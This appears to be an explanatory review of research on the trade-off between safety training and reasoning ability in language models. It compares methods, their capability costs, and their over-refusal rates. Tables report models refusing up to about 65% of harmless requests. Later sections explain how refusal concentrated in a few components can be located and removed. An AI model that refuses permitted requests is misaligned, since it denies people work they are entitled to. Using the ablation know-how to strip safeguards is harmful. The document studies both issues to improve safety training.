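| Qwen chat model, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after direct refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The direct refusals lowered the score by 30.9 points, more than the 22.6 points that reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered it by only 7.1 points, but the model still fulfilled almost a third of harmful requests. In LIMO-32B, another reasoning model from the same Qwen base, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by 8 points without reducing the harmful-response rate.

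The experiment by Huang and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. The safety data contained no reasoning problems, so nothing in the training rewarded the model for staying good at them. The direct refusals also trained it to think briefly, which may have shortened its reasoning in mathematics too.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used the same direct refusals but trained only rank-1 LoRA matrices in the MLP layers. The three distilled DeepSeek models they tested, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, became about as safe as after full fine-tuning and kept most of their reasoning ability, with slight drops in a few cases such as the 14B model's coding. Much of the tax therefore probably comes from how training changes the weights. In the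 14B model, full fine-tuning changed most layers along the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions, although one was apparently enough.

They explain this with a simplified linear model, in which

loss of the original ability ∝ overshoot / dimension of that ability

The overshoot is the LoRA rank minus the number of directions the new task needs. With rank 5 and a task that needs one direction, the overshoot is 4. An ability that uses 400 dimensions would then lose a tenth as much as one that uses 40. The theory predicts that LoRA helps most when refusal is simple and the ability to preserve is complex. This fits Xue and Mirzasoleiman's finding that the recipe stopped working on a model trained to follow instructions rather than to reason. However, they evaluated only safety and reasoning, and a model that refused every alarming-sounding question could do well on both.

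Sun and colleagues instead mix safety and reasoning problems during training and remove the conflict between their gradients. If g_s is the safety gradient and g_r the reasoning gradient, they replace g_s with

g_s − (min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²) × g_r

Suppose the reasoning gradient g_r is (1, 0) and the safety gradient g_s is (−3, 4). Their dot product is −3, so a step that improves safety would also undo some reasoning. The formula changes the safety gradient to (0, 4), which leaves reasoning unchanged as long as the step is small. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses a similar projection against the gradients of several abilities at once. In its survey of remedies, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another method, which reverses the usual freezing experiment and keeps the parameters that matter for reasoning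 frozen during safety training.

The table shows the tax in percentage points for distilled DeepSeek models of three sizes. The figures were calculated from Sun and colleagues' scores, averaged over five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. The first three rows are earlier safety-training methods.

| Safety training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STAR-1 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
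| Alpha-Align | 2.0 | 5.6 | 9.0 |
| TARS | 0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| SAVeR² | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

These taxes are far below 31 points, so the size of the tax depends heavily on the method. Sun and colleagues say their method effectively eliminates the tax, which is nearly right for the averages. But the 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. In the average, small gains on other tests offset a little under half of that loss. The projection seems to have helped preserve performance in both mathematics and coding. Without it, the same model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench. Leaving the reasoning problems out of training lowered the two scores by 2.5 and 3.6 points.

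### Refusing harmless requests

Sun and colleagues also gave harmless requests from three over-refusal tests to versions of the 7B model. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of harmful requests handled safely and the percentage of harmless requests answered.

| Version | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests handled safely | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 4.7% | 51.7% | 67.0 |
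| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3% | 73.9 |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% | 76.9 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7% | 97.1% | 51.4 |
| SAVeR², no harmless prompts in training | 47.7% | 99.0% | 68.4 |
| SAVeR², harmless prompts in training | 22.3% | 96.1% | 85.9 |

The original model answers about half of the harmful requests, and the first version of SAVeR² refuses about half of the harmless ones, so their combined scores are almost the same. Training on harmless prompts greatly reduced these refusals and lowered safety by 3 points, but the model still refused nearly five times as many harmless requests as the original. The identical safety scores also show that the 7B model with the 0.7-point tax was the first version, which refused 47.7% of harmless requests. Someone who looked only at its harmful-response rate and reasoning scores would have thought the protection had almost no downside.

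### When learning and safety have to conflict

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyse two ways of keeping a model safe while it learns a new task. In the first, the developer adds safety examples to the training data with a weight λ. The capability gap, meaning how far the trained model falls short of the best possible loss on the new task, is then at most

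λ × Σ P(x) × D_KL(safe answers to x ‖ task answers to x)

The sum runs over inputs x that occur in both datasets, and P(x) is how often x occurs in the safety data. If shared inputs make up 10% of the safety data, the divergence on them is 2, and λ is 0.5, then the gap is at most 0.1. If the datasets share no inputs, the bound is zero. A dataset of school mathematics problems and a dataset of requests for bomb-making instructions therefore don't have to conflict.

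This result assumes that the model can represent both sets of answers and that training reaches the best solution. Real training may not reach it, and Huang and colleagues, who trained sequentially, did not try to. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) proves a related result for reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, which is that safety need not degrade if the reward is statistically independent of safety.

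The second approach uses no safety data and keeps the weights within a distance ε of the aligned model's:

safety gap after training ≤ safety gap before + L × ε

L is the steepest rate at which the safety loss can change near the original weights. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee but rules out solutions to the new task that lie further from those weights. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with Llama-2-7B, this approach limited learning more than adding safety examples did. They used Orca, a general collection of instructions and answers, as their safety data, so the experiments show how two kinds of instruction data compete but provide little evidence about refusal.

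*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) provides evidence on refusal from tests of SafeLoRA, which projects LoRA updates onto a subspace derived from aligned and unaligned weights. In the Llama models, SafeLoRA improved safety on all four training datasets but consistently lowered accuracy on the fine-tuning task. Results for Qwen were mixed, and after training on one science dataset, an 8B model did worse on both safety and task accuracy.

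### Redundant units as a budget

To avoid the alignment tax, Li and Kim suggest training only the redundant units, about 20% of the model, for safety and freezing the rest. When they compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, many units that had served only utility had become complex or safety-critical, while the redundant units were still largely unused.

The researchers tested the idea on the original Llama-7B, a base model with no official chat version. They identified the redundant units from activations on the Alpaca dataset, then trained on the same data, making twice as many passes over it in the restricted run. MT-Bench scores helpfulness in conversation from 1 to 10.

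| Training | GSM8K | MMLU | BoolQ | MT-Bench, first turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.2% | 32.2% | 75.0% | 1.32 |
| All parameters | 8.8% | 37.8% | 79.1% | 2.83 |
| Redundant units only | 13.4% | 33.7% | 76.9% | 3.50 |

Full training lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics test, by only 0.44 points, about six questions, and raised the other scores. Training only the redundant units raised GSM8K accuracy 4.2 points above the original score. But it raised the MMLU score by only 1.5 points, compared with 5.6 for full training, and produced about half of full training's gain on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no reading questions. The restriction seems to have preserved the model's mathematical ability by limiting what it learned elsewhere.

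The experiment also includes no safety training. Li and Kim argue that the result should carry over because safety training is part of general alignment. That is possible, but refusal might need units that already detect harm, and redundant units by definition do little. A real test would train refusal into the redundant units and measure the model's performance on harmful requests, harmless requests and mathematics together.

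### Where three training methods put refusal

If a developer protects only a few components, refusal depends on those few. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, asked whether the training method determines how concentrated refusal is. They fully fine-tuned three base models with three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate good answers.
- Reasoning-augmented SFT adds a written explanation of why each request is safe or harmful.
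- ORPO teaches the model to prefer a good answer over a bad one.

To find where refusal was computed, they copied the activations of one part at a time between runs on harmful and harmless requests and measured how much the preference for refusing changed. They examined only MLP blocks and the strongest attention heads in the five layers with the largest effects, so "spread evenly" in the table means evenly among those parts.

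| Model and method | Harmful-response rate, StrongREJECT | Harmless requests refused, XSTest | Where refusal is computed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 34.3% | 59.6% | one head stands out, and it suppresses refusal |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% | mainly one late MLP block |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ORPO | 1.2% | 34.4% | several MLP blocks |
| Gemma-2-9B, SFT | 31.0% | 36.0% | spread evenly |
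| Gemma-2-9B, reasoning | 7.9% | 0.8% | unevenly, mainly MLP blocks |
| Gemma-2-9B, ORPO | 0.0% | 31.6% | spread evenly |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 7.4% | 62.4% | late MLP blocks |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 4.3% | 24.0% | MLP blocks, one of which suppresses refusal |
| Qwen3-8B, ORPO | 3.8% | 32.0% | late MLP blocks |

Both the method and the model clearly matter. In all three models, reasoning-augmented training produced a refusal direction different from those of the other two methods, but Qwen relied on MLP blocks under every method. The table also shows that plain SFT fulfilled the most StrongREJECT requests in every model and refused the most harmless ones. This is evidence against the idea that over-refusal is simply a consequence of making a model safer.

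The comparison has weaknesses. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so it used 11,179 different prompts from the 20,000 that the other methods shared, which may partly explain its low harmful-response rates. The comparison used phrase matching to identify over-refusals. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same Gemma model twice with the same settings, it switched from refusing to complying on 7% of a set of harmless prompts.

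They conclude that none of the methods achieves three goals at once: refusal spread over many components, safety gains that don't reduce capability, and safety behaviour that small, local edits can correct. This conclusion is based on nine trained models and doesn't prove the goals are incompatible. Gemma with reasoning-augmented training comes fairly close, with 0.8% over-refusal and general knowledge that stayed roughly stable when they pushed its activations towards refusal. One of their objections to that method, that long explanations cost more to generate, doesn't concern any of the three goals.

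More generally, the first and third goals conflict because relying on one component makes refusal easier to correct but also easier to break. Suppose a model refuses when a score is above 1. If one component contributes 2 to the score, a developer can correct an unwanted refusal by weakening that component, but damage to it could also end refusal altogether. If ten components contribute 0.2 each, the model still refuses after losing any one of them, because the score is still 1.8, so a developer can't correct an unwanted refusal by editing just one.

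Nguyen and colleagues saw this in Gemma. After SFT, steering a single attention head hardly changed the harmful-response rate, which they attribute to other heads with similar effects. Steering whole layers of the ORPO model away from refusal lowered over-refusal from 31.2% to 20.4%, with only a marginal rise in harmful responses. So refusal that is spread over many components may still be correctable along one direction that runs through them, but that direction is then also a single point of failure. In Llama, even mild steering of whole layers cut the SFT model's accuracy on 200 MMLU questions from 35.5% to 16.5%.

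Concentration is also a risk when nobody is trying to remove refusal. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* models safety as a small set of weight directions along which the loss rises steeply. Harmless training may start at right angles to them, but the curvature of its own loss can bend its path towards them. Under the paper's assumptions, movement along the safety directions grows with the square of training time t, and the damage grows with the square of that movement:

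damage ∝ λ × γ² × t⁴

Here λ is the steepness of the safety loss and γ is how strongly training bends towards it. Early in training, doubling the time would multiply the damage by 16. A sharper safeguard has a larger λ, so the same drift does more damage.

Knowing which components produce refusal can also help someone remove them. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their analysis, but justify publishing it by arguing that making models more robust requires understanding how current training fails.

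### Two protections with the same average

Suppose two protections, A and B, both leave a model refusing 95% of harmful requests. A freezes a small circuit, while B spreads refusal through much of the network and uses a strong penalty to keep it there. Each drawback gets a score from 0 to 100, where a higher score means a smaller drawback.

| Measure | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original accuracy kept | 98 | 90 |
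| Harmless requests answered | 96 | 70 |
| Gain from new training kept | 90 | 55 |
| Refusals left after removing the most important 1% of components | 16 | 85 |
| Average | 75 | 75 |

Protections A and B have equal averages but suit different developers. A company that runs the model on its own servers and controls all further training might choose A. One that releases the weights and expects others to modify them might accept B's lower accuracy and extra refusals.

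A different average can also reverse the ranking. The harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low scores, is 42 for A and 72 for B. Without the test of dependence, which most protection studies omit, the ordinary averages would be 95 for A and 72 for B.
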